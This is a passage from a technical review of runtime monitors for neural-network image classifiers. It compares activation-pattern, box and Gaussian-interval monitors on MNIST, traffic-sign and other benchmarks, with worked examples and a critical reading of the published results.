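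Images that raise an alarm are much more likely to be misclassified than images chosen at random, of which 1.19% are errors. The share of alarms that fall on errors is nine times that rate at distance 0 and about 27 times at distance 2. But most alarms are false at every setting, including 41 of the 60 at distance 2, where the monitor also misses 100 of the 119 errors.

Increasing γ from 0 to 1 removes 527 false alarms and loses 38 detections, or about 14 false alarms removed for each extra miss. Increasing it from 1 to 2 removes fewer than five per extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm is in the application compared with a wrong answer.

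The error counts are small, so the figures are uncertain. With 60 alarms, the 95% margin of error on the 31.66% is about 12 percentage points either way. Cheng and colleagues report no result for a softmax threshold on the same network, so readers can't tell from the table whether checking the patterns is a better way to find errors than checking confidence.

Every image in this test was an ordinary digit, and the monitor's task was to find the ones the network misclassified. The table therefore measures error detection, not detection of out-of-distribution images such as shirts, Japanese characters or digits left out of training. Henzinger and colleagues later ran the monitor on held-out digits when they compared it with their own box-based monitor.

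Cheng and colleagues tested a second network on German traffic signs, monitoring only the class "stop sign". At distance 0 the monitor raised an alarm on 32.92% of images, and they concluded that the stored set was too narrow. At distance 3 it raised an alarm on 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of these were misclassified. All the published percentages for this network fit a total of 240 images, so the last figure, though much better than the MNIST result, would represent only 6 errors in 11 alarms.

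### What an alarm proves

Cheng and colleagues claim that their monitor, unlike those that rely on statistics, offers a "sure guarantee" because its reports of unseen patterns are "always genuine". They argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify for safety, because road conditions will probably differ from those in a car's test data, and a probability estimated from that data may then no longer hold.

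The claim is correct in a narrow sense. The program adds the pattern of every correctly classified training image to the set for its digit, and enlarging the set never removes a pattern. Any input's pattern that is outside the set for the digit 3 therefore differs in more than γ positions from the pattern of every training image of a 3 that the network classified correctly.

But the guarantee is only that the pattern is new, not that the answer is wrong. On MNIST at distance 0, about 89% of the alarms correctly flagged a new pattern for a digit that the network had read correctly. The share of alarms that fall on errors is an ordinary statistic, and Cheng and colleagues say in a footnote that expecting the same share in service assumes no shift in the data, the assumption they wanted the guarantee to avoid.

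Henzinger and colleagues call a stored set converged if no further image from the known classes would enlarge it. If a set has converged, an alarm proves that the image lies outside the class the network predicted. The MNIST sets were far from converged at distance 0, where 684 correctly classified digits had new patterns, and 41 such digits remained at distance 2. In practice, a developer can't confirm convergence, because another handwritten digit could always produce a new pattern.

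The monitor gives no guarantee about the images it accepts. It reduces 784 pixels to a pattern of 40 bits, so very different images can have the same pattern. Activations of 0.01 and 10 both become a 1, so a shirt that switches on the same neurons as an 8, but much more weakly, would pass.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest tracking how often unseen patterns appear. If they become frequent, the inputs have probably changed and the network may need an update. At distance 2, ordinary digits cause about 6 alarms per 1,000 images, so a steady rate of 50 per 1,000 would be strong evidence of a change, even if nobody checked whether individual alarms were right.

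### Layers with too many neurons

Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of a binary decision diagram (BDD) at around 200 variables. Henzinger and colleagues built a BDD monitor for the 40 neurons of the MNIST network without trouble, though it ran more slowly than their own monitor. On a network with 84 neurons in its last hidden layer, however, the construction used up 8 GB of memory. The size of the diagram depends on the patterns and the order of the variables as well as the number of neurons, so a limit of 200 is optimistic for some networks.

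For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that matter most to the predicted class. They measure each neuron's effect by the absolute value of the partial derivative of the class's logit with respect to the neuron's activation, and keep the neurons with the largest values. For the last hidden layer, this needs no extra computation because the derivative is the weight that connects the neuron to the class. In the traffic sign test, they kept 21 of the 84 neurons (25%).

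The neurons left out may take any value, so the selection also makes the monitor more permissive. The selection may exclude useful neurons, because a neuron with a small weight has little influence on the class's score but might still switch on for an unusual image and not for ordinary ones.

### Allowing for small changes in the image

Enlarging the stored set by Hamming distance treats all neurons alike. At distance 1, the monitor accepts a stored pattern with any one neuron switched off, whether that neuron's activation was strong or barely above zero, although a slight change of lighting could switch off only a weakly active one. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a version that calculates which bits a small change could flip.

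The developer chooses a limit Δ on how much each pixel may change. For every training image, the program calculates lower and upper bounds on each monitored neuron's value over all changes within that limit. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.5 and 0.8 has a weighted sum of 0.2. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the sum can be as low as 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1 and as high as 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5. The neuron could be on or off, so the program stores a dash for it. If each input can change by up to 0.05, the sum stays between 0.05 and 0.35, so the program stores a 1.

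The program passes these ranges from layer to layer. They are cautious estimates and may be wider than the values the network could produce, which adds dashes and makes the monitor accept more patterns. A dash takes little space in a BDD because the diagram skips that neuron, so a pattern such as 1--0 stands for four patterns but needs only two nodes.

Cheng proves that this monitor never raises an alarm on an image if every pixel is within Δ of the same pixel in some training image. The developer can instead apply the limit to the values at an earlier hidden layer, and the guarantee then covers images that are similar to a training image at that layer.

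Cheng developed the method after using such monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network generated waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. Small changes in the light during the day caused false alarms, and enlarging the set with validation images did not stop them. The best ordinary monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%, which the robust version reduced to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but gives no figures. Cheng also does not say whether this monitor stored on-off patterns or ranges of neuron values, which the method also supports. Some monitors in the trial had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm. None of these tests used MNIST, so it is unclear how many false alarms on digits the method would remove.

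The same paper proposes storing more than one bit per neuron. With two bits, the monitor can distinguish four ranges of activation, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. This recovers some of the information about activation strength that a single bit loses, but it doubles the number of variables in the diagram. The 2023 tutorial adds that the Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two activations are, since moving from the second range to the third changes both bits, while jumping from the first to the third changes only one.

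### Comparing patterns without a diagram

In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) store the on-off patterns from training in a plain table of bits instead of a BDD, because they consider the 2018 monitor too inefficient for any modern network. A graphics processor compares a new image's pattern with all the stored ones in parallel, using the XOR operation, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. The number of ones is the Hamming distance, and the monitor's score is the distance to the nearest stored pattern.

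Olber and colleagues also extend the patterns to convolutional layers. A layer with 512 filters, each producing a 28 by 28 map, outputs more than 400,000 numbers, which would make the pattern far too long. They therefore keep only the largest value in each map, which leaves 512, and turn a value into a 1 if it exceeds a chosen percentile. The monitor can use several layers at once, either by adding up their scaled distances or by taking a vote across layers.

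Unlike Liang and colleagues in ODIN's main experiments, they chose the monitor's settings with one set of unusual images and measured its performance on another. The table gives their results for VGG-16, a large image classifier, with MNIST digits as the normal images.

| Monitor | AUROC | Accuracy at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (a second network that reconstructs the image) | 1.000 | 99.8% |
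| On-off patterns, layers vote | none (gives only yes or no) | 99.0% |
| On-off patterns, distances added | 1.000 | 98.1% |
| Energy | 0.988 | 94.7% |
| Mahalanobis (distance from typical activations) | 1.000 | 93.9% |
| ODIN | 0.981 | 93.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.937 | 91.4% |

The best monitors have nearly the same AUROC here. The unusual images came from other datasets, including clothing, typeface characters and colour photographs, and several methods ranked nearly all of them as more suspicious than the digits. The accuracies differ more because they depend on a threshold that the experimenters set using other unusual images. The Mahalanobis score ranked images almost perfectly but gave the wrong result for about 6% of them, compared with 1% to 2% for the patterns. The autoencoder did better than both without using the classifier's activations.

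The patterns had the highest average AUROC across all the datasets on VGG-16, 0.914 compared with 0.884 for Mahalanobis. On ResNet-50, another large classifier, their lead over ODIN was only 0.0006. When the normal images were from CIFAR-10, ODIN was clearly better on both networks. Checking one image with the patterns took 8 milliseconds on VGG-16, compared with 3 for the energy score and 217 for Mahalanobis.

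The drawback of this flexibility is the number of settings. *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023) reports that performance varies strongly with the choice of layer and threshold. For a network trained on clothing, patterns from one layer with the percentile set to 30 separated clothing from MNIST digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. With the percentile at 90, accuracy was 64% for digits and 79% for noise. A developer who doesn't know which kind of unusual image to expect has no good way to choose between the two settings.

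The supplement also gives a reason why on-off bits might be enough. A training image that leaves a ReLU neuron off doesn't change that neuron's incoming weights, so the pattern records which neurons the image helped to train. This explains why the pattern carries information, but the strength of an activation could still add more.

*TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor that also stores patterns for each class, but builds them from eight numbers taken from the input, the hidden activations and the output. It learns a trusted range for each number from clean data. To match a new input against these ranges, it turns each number into a thermometer code, in which a higher value switches on more bits. With four levels, the codes could be 000, 001, 011 and 111. Neighbouring levels always differ in exactly one bit, whereas in the two-bit sequence 00, 01, 10, 11 the middle two levels differ in both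 bits. The monitor also combines the alarms from successive inputs, so it can detect a persistent fault or attack within a few inputs while limiting false alarms.

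## Storing the range of neuron values as boxes

The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 stores, for each digit, the lowest and highest value that each watched neuron took on the training images. If the network classifies a new image as a 3 but some watched neuron's activation lies outside its range for 3s, the monitor raises an alarm. These ranges can distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 10, which an on-off pattern treats alike.

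With two neurons, the two ranges form a rectangle, and an image's activations are a point inside or outside it. With d neurons, the ranges form a box in d dimensions. If V is the set of recorded activations, the tightest box around them is

$$B(V) = [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_d, u_d], \qquad l_i = \min_{v \in V} v_i, \quad u_i = \max_{v \in V} v_i$$

A box for 40 neurons takes 80 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, however many training images it covers. The program can build the box one image at a time, moving a limit whenever an activation falls outside it. Checking a new image takes at most 80 comparisons.

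### Building the boxes

A single box per digit can include a lot of empty space. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar and others without. If the two forms produce activations in separate regions, a box around both also covers the space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore split each digit's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. The procedure for one layer has four steps.

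1. Run the training images through the trained network and record the layer's activations for every image that it classifies correctly, sorted by digit.
2. Split each digit's activations into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of each neuron.
4. In service, look up the boxes for the digit that the network predicts, and accept the image if its activations lie inside at least one of them.

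The clustering method is k-means, which places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. The program chooses k by increasing it one step at a time until another cluster would reduce the total squared distance between points and their centres by less than a share τ. For MNIST, τ was 0.07, or 7%. A smaller τ gives more and tighter boxes.

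An image has to satisfy all the limits of one box. If it fits one box on some neurons and another box on the rest, the monitor rejects it.

### A worked example with two neurons

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network, whose weights their conference slides also show. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, called A and B here:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2)$$

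$$y_A = 1.1h_1 + 0.2h_2, \qquad y_B = 0.1h_1 + 0.8h_2$$

There are nine training points, and the network classifies all of them correctly.

| Class | Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden neurons (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
| A | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| A | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) |
| B | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) |
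| B | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.27) |
| B | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.30) |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0.39) |

With one cluster per class, the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

For the input (0.3, 0.7), the hidden neurons output 0.50 and 0.51. The scores are 0.652 for A and 0.458 for B, so the network predicts A. Both activations are within A's ranges, the second exactly at its upper limit, so the monitor accepts the prediction. For the input (0.2, 0.3), the activations are 0.20 and 0.24, and the scores are 0.268 for A and 0.212 for B. The network again predicts A, but both activations are below A's ranges, so the monitor raises an alarm.

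An on-off monitor would accept the second input because both hidden neurons are on, as they are for every training point of class A. The input's softmax confidence is 0.514, slightly higher than the 0.507 of the correctly classified training point (0.5, 0.5), so any softmax threshold that rejected the new input would also reject that training point.

### What the boxes guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions. The first is that the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build the boxes, because each box is constructed to contain the inputs it was built from.

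The second proposition applies only to converged boxes, which no further image of the known digits would enlarge. A monitor with such boxes accepts every input that the network classifies correctly, so an input that raises an alarm cannot belong to the predicted class. The same is true of a monitor with a converged set of patterns.

Neither proposition covers the inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts. An unknown digit, for example, may produce activations inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of monitor in parallel for such cases.

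Convergence is a demanding condition. Suppose a box covers m training images, and a new image comes from the same source. Each of the m + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest value on a given neuron, so the chance that the new one exceeds the upper limit is at most 1/(m + 1). The same is true of the lower limit. A box for d neurons has 2d limits, so

$$P(\text{new image falls outside}) \le \frac{2d}{m+1}$$

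For 40 neurons and 6,000 images, this is about 1.3%. For the 280 neurons in the network's last three hidden layers, it is 9.3%. These are upper bounds, and the true rates may be much lower, partly because one odd image often falls outside several neurons' ranges at once. But the network has learned from the training images, so its activations for new digits may vary more than the calculation assumes. More data reduces the chance of a new extreme value, but never to zero.

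Clustering makes convergence harder because ten clusters of 600 images give ten tighter boxes, each with limits based on only a tenth of the data. This is why Henzinger and colleagues used a coarser τ of 0.3 for German traffic signs, where each class has fewer than 1,000 training images, and also widened the boxes by 10%.

There are two kinds of false alarm. If the activations are just outside a box, the box is too tight and the developer can enlarge it. If they are far outside, the network has processed the image unlike any training image, which suggests that it needs more training data.

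### Testing with held-out digits

The main experiment is the held-out-digit test described earlier, in which the network learns only the first k digits. On MNIST, the monitor covered the output layer and the three hidden layers before it, which have 160, 80 and 40 neurons. Each layer has its own boxes, and the monitor accepts an image only if all four layers accept it.

An alarm counts as correct whenever the network misclassifies the image. This includes every unknown digit and any known digit that the network gets wrong. The misclassified known digits hardly matter when k is 2, because most test images then show unknown digits. When k is 9, about 10% of the test images show unknown digits and nearly 1% show misclassified known digits, so about one in twelve of the images that the monitor should reject shows a known digit.

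Henzinger and colleagues compared the boxes with the softmax baseline at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, and with the on-off patterns of Cheng and colleagues. With k classes, the softmax confidence can't fall below 1/k, so they rescaled each threshold α to the available range:

$$t = \frac{1}{k} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With two known digits, the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 become 0.95 and 0.995. With nine, they become 0.911 and 0.991.

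Even with this adjustment, the softmax monitor did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few digits. A plot for clothing images shows why high thresholds are necessary. The network was trained on three classes, so its softmax values could lie anywhere on a triangle whose corners represent complete confidence in one class. But most lay at the corners or along the edges, and so did most values for images from a fourth class it was not trained on.

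The softmax rule is a box monitor that checks only the output layer. It requires the predicted class's value to lie between α and 1 and puts no limits on the other values. Henzinger and colleagues also tried applying the softmax threshold to images that the boxes had accepted, but found no combination that was better than the boxes alone.

The paper presents the full comparison as bar charts, with no table of detection and false alarm rates. The published code stores the underlying results in separate files. The paper's text does not rank boxes and on-off patterns overall, except by running time.

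The box monitor watched four layers, while the on-off monitor watched only the last hidden layer, as its designers recommend. The paper doesn't give the Hamming distance γ used for the on-off monitor, although γ strongly affects how often that monitor raises an alarm. A difference between the bars could therefore come from the layers or from γ rather than from storing ranges instead of bits.

### Watching several layers

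In a separate experiment, Henzinger and colleagues tested all seven combinations of the last three hidden layers on MNIST. Adding a layer to the monitor can only add alarms, because an image has to pass the check at every layer. They found that most of the extra alarms were correct.

The last hidden layer was enough when the network was trained on many digits, but combining layers detected more than any single layer did when it was trained on few. This is possibly because a network trained to separate only 0s from 1s can discard most other features of the image before the last hidden layer, while earlier layers still retain some of them.

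A developer could also join the layers into one long list of activations and draw boxes around that. With one box per digit, the result would be the same, since the joint box combines the limits of all the layers. The results differ only with clusters, because a joint cluster captures which activations occur together across layers, while separate boxes allow any combination. Henzinger and colleagues kept the layers separate because clustering works less well with more dimensions, and because they expected the dependencies between layers to matter less.

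### Balls and octagons

Besides boxes, Henzinger and colleagues tried balls, which accept every point within a fixed distance of a centre, and shapes they call octagons, which are boxes with their corners cut off.

Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons have different ranges. In the worked example, class A spans 0.22 on the first neuron but only 0.06 on the second. A ball that covers the first range has a radius of at least 0.11, so it extends well beyond the second range on both sides.

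An octagon adds limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. In the example, the sums h₁ + h₂ for class A run from 0.75 to 1.00. The new point (0.50, 0.51) has a sum of 1.01, so an octagon would reject it, although the box accepts it. Octagons are tighter than boxes, so they can catch more unknown digits but also raise more false alarms. They also store more numbers. With 40 neurons there are 780 pairs, and the limits on their sums and differences raise the total from 80 numbers to 3,200.

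On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons in the last hidden layer, with fewer false alarms. The boxes took 2 seconds and the octagons took 121. The boxes had an advantage in detection because they covered three more layers, but the difference in time would grow if the octagons covered those layers too.

### How long it takes

A monitor with boxes in four layers checked the 10,000 MNIST test images in 2.1 seconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per image, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The on-off monitor took 17 seconds with a single layer.

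Building the box monitor takes about 166 seconds, more than three times as long as the 48 seconds for the on-off monitor. Clustering takes 158.8 seconds of that time, and constructing the boxes takes about 8. The developer does this work only once, before the system goes into service. Henzinger and colleagues compare the 8 seconds with the 48 and list clustering separately in their runtime table. In their slides, they identify clustering as the current bottleneck for larger networks and propose a method that processes the data in a stream.

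### Two results that used the test images

The bar charts include a second series for the boxes, in which the monitor also learns from the test images of the known digits. Henzinger and colleagues say they added it to simulate converged boxes. The first proposition guarantees that the monitor accepts every image it was built from, so the false alarms disappear in this series. Their absence is therefore not evidence of how the monitor would handle digits from new writers.

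The detection rate in this series often barely changed, even though the boxes were larger. Most of the unknown digits that the original monitor caught were therefore more than slightly outside the limits. However, the test was mild, because the test set adds only one image for every six in the training set, and the boxes may not have grown much.

The experiment on enlarging the boxes also used the test images. For each image outside the boxes, the program calculates how much larger a box would have to be to include it. In the worked example, the rejected point has an activation of 0.24 on the second neuron. A's range on that neuron is centred on 0.48 and extends 0.03 to either side. The point is 0.24 from the centre, so the box would have to be eight times as wide to include it.

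On MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues read this figure off a plot of the results and recommend it to avoid false alarms altogether. It is the smallest enlargement that worked for these images, so a new image of a known digit could still fall outside the boxes.

For digits from the same source, the resulting error is probably small. The 9% was determined by about 5,000 known digits, so the chance that the next one needs a larger enlargement than all of them is roughly 1 in 5,000. The unknown digits did not influence the choice of enlargement, so that choice does not inflate the detection rate. But the 9% comes from one network and one split of the digits, and there is no evidence that it would be right for another network or for handwriting from a different population. A developer should choose the enlargement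 on validation images, then measure both rates on fresh ones.

### A monitor that asks a person for labels

A box only shows whether an image's neuron values fall inside it, and it stays fixed once built. *Into the Unknown* describes a monitor that instead measures how far an image's activations are from those of the predicted class. When the distance is too large, the monitor prompts a person for the correct label, and it uses these labels to learn new classes.

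The first steps are the same as for boxes, including the clustering. For a cluster with centre c, let rᵢ be the radius of its box on neuron i, which is half the width of the range. The distance of an image with activations p is then

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

The neuron that deviates most, relative to its usual range, determines the distance. If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. It raises an alarm when this distance exceeds the predicted class's threshold, which starts at 1.

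In the worked example, the average of class A's activations is (0.40, 0.48), and the radii are 0.11 and 0.03. The accepted input has a distance of 1 and the rejected input a distance of 8, so the monitor also shows how unusual the rejected input is. With this distance, however, the first proposition can fail if the centre is the average of the points rather than the middle of the box. In the example, the training point with activations (0.52, 0.48) would then have a distance of 1.09 and raise an alarm.

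After each alarm, the person gives the true label and the program adds the image to its dataset. If the network was right after all, the alarm was false. When the share of correct alarms falls below 0.9, the program recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold of the class. For a false alarm at distance d, the new threshold is

$$d^*_{\text{new}} = d^* + (d - d^*) \cdot \frac{s^*}{s}$$

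Here s is the number of images of that class collected so far, and s* is a fixed number, 300 for MNIST. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a false alarm occurs at distance 1.6. The threshold rises to 1.6 if 300 images of the class have been collected, but only to 1.3 if 600 have. A single false alarm therefore changes the threshold less as more images are collected.

If the person names a class that the network doesn't know, the image counts towards learning it. After 300 images, the program replaces the network's output layer with a larger one, retrains, and builds a monitor for the new class. The retrained network assists the monitoring and is not meant to replace the original classifier.

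For MNIST, the network started with five digits, and the monitor watched only the 40-neuron layer. The monitor was limited to 3,000 label requests, equal to 5% of the training set size. Learning the other five digits at 300 labels each takes at least 1,500 requests. The same procedure was also run with boxes, a softmax threshold of 0.9, and random alarms on 5% of images. The results are averages over five runs.

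| Monitor | Share of alarms that were correct | Digits known at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Distance with changing thresholds | 0.81 | 10 |
| Softmax confidence below 0.9 | 0.71 | 10 |
| Boxes | 0.60 | 10 |
| Random alarms | 0.48 | 6 |

Out of every 100 questions, about 19 were unnecessary with the distance monitor, 29 with softmax and 40 with boxes. Softmax's lead over boxes is surprising, given its weakness in the 2019 experiment. But the box monitor used one layer instead of four, and the table reports only the share of alarms that were correct. A monitor can score well on this measure by raising few alarms, even if it misses many unknown digits.

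Correct alarms also became harder to raise as the networks learned more digits. At the start, half of the images were unknown, so even random alarms were right about half of the time. Once a network has learned all ten digits, an alarm is correct only if the network has misclassified an image. The random monitor learned slowly, so it had more unknown digits left to flag, which puts its 0.48 closer to the boxes' 0.60 than it would be under equal conditions.

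With the distance monitor, the adapted network reached 97% accuracy on all ten digits, compared with 99% for one trained on the full dataset from the start. Retraining the network took 26 seconds on average and rebuilding the monitor 59 seconds. The number of questions from the distance monitor fell over time, while the number from the softmax monitor tended to rise as new classes arrived. *Into the Unknown* suggests that a network is less confident about classes it has learned from few examples.

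The digit result does not hold on every dataset. On clothing, the adapted network reached 79%, compared with 91% for full training. On traffic signs, softmax had the highest share of correct alarms (0.75), followed by boxes (0.70) and the distance monitor (0.67).

The method also needs a person who can answer its questions immediately, and the tests assumed one was always available. The 2023 version of *Into the Unknown* adds a procedure that doesn't require anyone to answer questions while the classifier is in use. It retrains the network beforehand so that the monitor detects more of the unusual inputs, without making the classifier less accurate.

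### Choosing the size of the boxes

Henzinger and colleagues used the same clustering parameter for all digits and layers and did not study how its value affects the results. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) studied this effect with the same network design in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*.

They measure how much of the single large box the smaller boxes still cover. They divide each side of the large box into as many equal parts as there are data points, leaving out any neuron that never varies, and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. They don't use volume because a cluster's box often has zero width on some neurons, for instance when a neuron is off for every image in the cluster, and its volume is then zero.

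The example has five points in two dimensions, so the large box around them has 5 × 5 = 25 cells. This box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first axis and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. Three of the points form a cluster whose box runs from 0.1 to 0.2 on the first axis and from 0.5 to 1.0 on the second. The box around the other two runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.3. The two small boxes touch 4 and 3 cells, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%. A single box would also have accepted the other 72%, which is empty space.

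Wu and colleagues also build boxes from training images that the network misclassified. If an image lies in both a box of correct predictions and a box of wrong ones for the same digit, the monitor outputs "uncertain" instead of "accept". The monitor still rejects any image outside all the boxes of correct predictions, so the additional boxes don't change which images are rejected. On MNIST, these boxes are built from few images, because the network had 99.76% accuracy on the training images and so misclassified only about 144 of them, or about 14 per digit on average.

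Wu and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST digits as normal images and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures as unusual ones. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. The monitors at the output layer raised very few false alarms on digit images but missed very many clothing pictures. A smaller τ reduced the misses considerably for some digits and made almost no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9.

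The misses suggest a problem with boxes in general, since clothing looks far less like a digit than another digit does. Boxes also did poorly in a later comparison of nineteen monitors on one MNIST network, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the boxes being too large. In most cases, the number of correctly accepted digits began to fall only when τ was below 0.1, so the boxes at larger values could have been smaller without causing false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues chose 0.07, which is already in the range where the boxes start to reject ordinary digits.

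A very small τ can shrink a box to a single point that no new image will match, because its cluster may contain only one image. The "uncertain" verdicts also disappear at small values of τ. This might mean that the network separates right and wrong predictions well, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it might also mean the boxes are too small to be useful.

They recommend choosing τ separately for each digit and layer, and report that this always gave a higher F1 score than using one common value. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. But the common value could also be chosen for every digit and layer, so the best separate values can't score lower on the images used to choose them. Only a test on other images could show that the improvement is real.

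Developers have no rule for choosing which layer to watch. The output layer worked best for MNIST, but for a network trained on images of clothing, the fourth-to-last layer usually worked better than the three after it.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a way to cluster training points by their on-off patterns. In an example with a small ReLU network, it first groups the points that switch on exactly the same neurons, then merges these groups into 30 clusters by Hamming distance and draws a box around the activations in each. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, every activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the limits of a box correspond to linear inequalities on the input. A developer can therefore work out which inputs with that pattern the monitor accepts.

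Boxes are also used for tasks other than classification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to a model that finds runways in camera images for landing aircraft, and describes them as fast and rather simple. For each runway the model detects, the box monitor checks the values in the layer just before the output to catch detections that are likely to be wrong. Two other monitors check whether the operating conditions are permitted and whether the image has unusual properties.

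## Measuring how far activations lie from their usual values

The most extreme training images set the limits of a box, so one badly written 3 can widen a neuron's range for every later 3. The monitor that Hashemi and colleagues proposed in 2021 instead uses each neuron's average and spread, which barely change when one image among 6,000 is odd.

### Gaussian intervals and a vote

To build the monitor, the developer runs the training images through the network and calculates, for each digit and each watched neuron, the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The monitor therefore treats an activation as normal if it lies in the interval

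$$[\mu - 2\sigma,\ \mu + 2\sigma]$$

When the network classifies a new image as a 3, the monitor uses the intervals for 3. It counts the neurons whose values fall inside their intervals and raises an alarm if the count is below a threshold. If the monitor checks several layers, each layer has its own count and threshold, and the monitor accepts the image only if every count reaches its threshold.

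The Gaussian intervals are much narrower than the sides of a single box. Among 6,000 values from a bell curve, the highest typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a box extends nearly twice as far from the mean as the interval does. More training images would widen the box, while the interval would approach a fixed width.

The vote is necessary because the intervals are so narrow. A bell curve has 95.45% of its area within two standard deviations of the mean. If 40 neurons were independent, a normal input would have all of them in range with probability 0.9545⁴⁰, or about 16%. A monitor that required every neuron to be in range, as a box does, would reject the other 84% of normal inputs. This rejection rate falls quickly if the monitor requires slightly fewer votes.

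| Votes required out of 40 | Normal inputs accepted, if neurons are independent |
|---|---|
| 40 | 16% |
| 39 | 45% |
| 38 | 73% |
| 37 | 89% |
| 36 | 97% |

A developer could also avoid the problem by widening the intervals. Cheng and colleagues describe a version with three standard deviations in their 2023 tutorial. About 90% of normal inputs would then have all 40 neurons in range, but the monitor would no longer flag an image for which many neurons are only moderately far from their means.

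Neurons in the same layer are not independent, so a developer can't use the table to choose a threshold. The developer has to set it using the votes for real normal images, so the false alarm rate doesn't depend on the bell curve being accurate. Hashemi and colleagues checked the curve by plotting the values of one random neuron from each of three layers, for four datasets. They found a very accurate fit in four of the twelve plots and a somewhat different shape in five, including one of the three for MNIST. Some mismatch is unavoidable after ReLU, because a neuron that is often off outputs many zeros, which no bell curve can match.

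The vote does not depend on how far a neuron's activation is outside its interval. The image loses one vote for an activation 20 standard deviations from the mean, the same as for an activation 2.1 standard deviations away.

### Results on held-out digits

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the test in which the network learns the first k digits and the rest are unknown. They compared their monitor with the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues on the same network design. Both monitors watched all the fully connected hidden layers. For each k, they chose a voting threshold that gave their monitor a false alarm rate similar to that of the boxes.

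They describe their monitor as mostly comparable to the boxes or better across the four datasets. Its clear advantage was on CIFAR-10, not on MNIST. The MNIST results appear only as curves. The axes run from 65% to 95% for detection and from 0 to 60% for false alarms, so both monitors' results varied a great deal with the number of known digits.

Matching false-alarm rates makes this comparison fairer than one with arbitrary thresholds, but it covers only the rates that the boxes produce. A comparison at 20% false alarms is of little use to a developer who can tolerate 2%.

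A separate MNIST study gives exact figures for different layers. If the pooling steps count as layers, layers 5 to 8 would be the fully connected ones, with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons. The false alarm rate is given as published, but the paper defines it ambiguously.

| Layers watched | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
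| 6 and 7 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| 7 and 8 | 6.8% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| 5 and 6 | 8.3% | 70.3% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |

Among single layers, layer 5 had the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate. Adding it to layers 6 to 8 raised detection by only 0.5 percentage points and false alarms by 2.3 points, so monitoring layers 6 to 8 without it is the better choice in this study, although layer 7 alone already gives 73.0% detection at 5.4% false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many digits the network was trained on in this test, and the detection rate may depend on that.

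The best of these monitors missed one unusual image in five. Hashemi and colleagues, two of whom worked at the car maker Audi, write that both their own monitor and the boxes sometimes have low detection rates and high false alarm rates, which they call "problematic for industrial applications".

They also conclude that handling outliers through votes matters more than capturing how neurons vary together, because their monitor ignores those relationships and still did at least as well as the boxes. The evidence is weak because boxes capture the relationships only crudely, by dividing a class into clusters.

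### Two neurons that rise and fall together

Checking each neuron's value against a separate interval can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. A drawing in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues shows two neurons whose values form a narrow slanted ellipse. A point beside the ellipse can lie within the normal range of each neuron, even though no normal image produces values near it.

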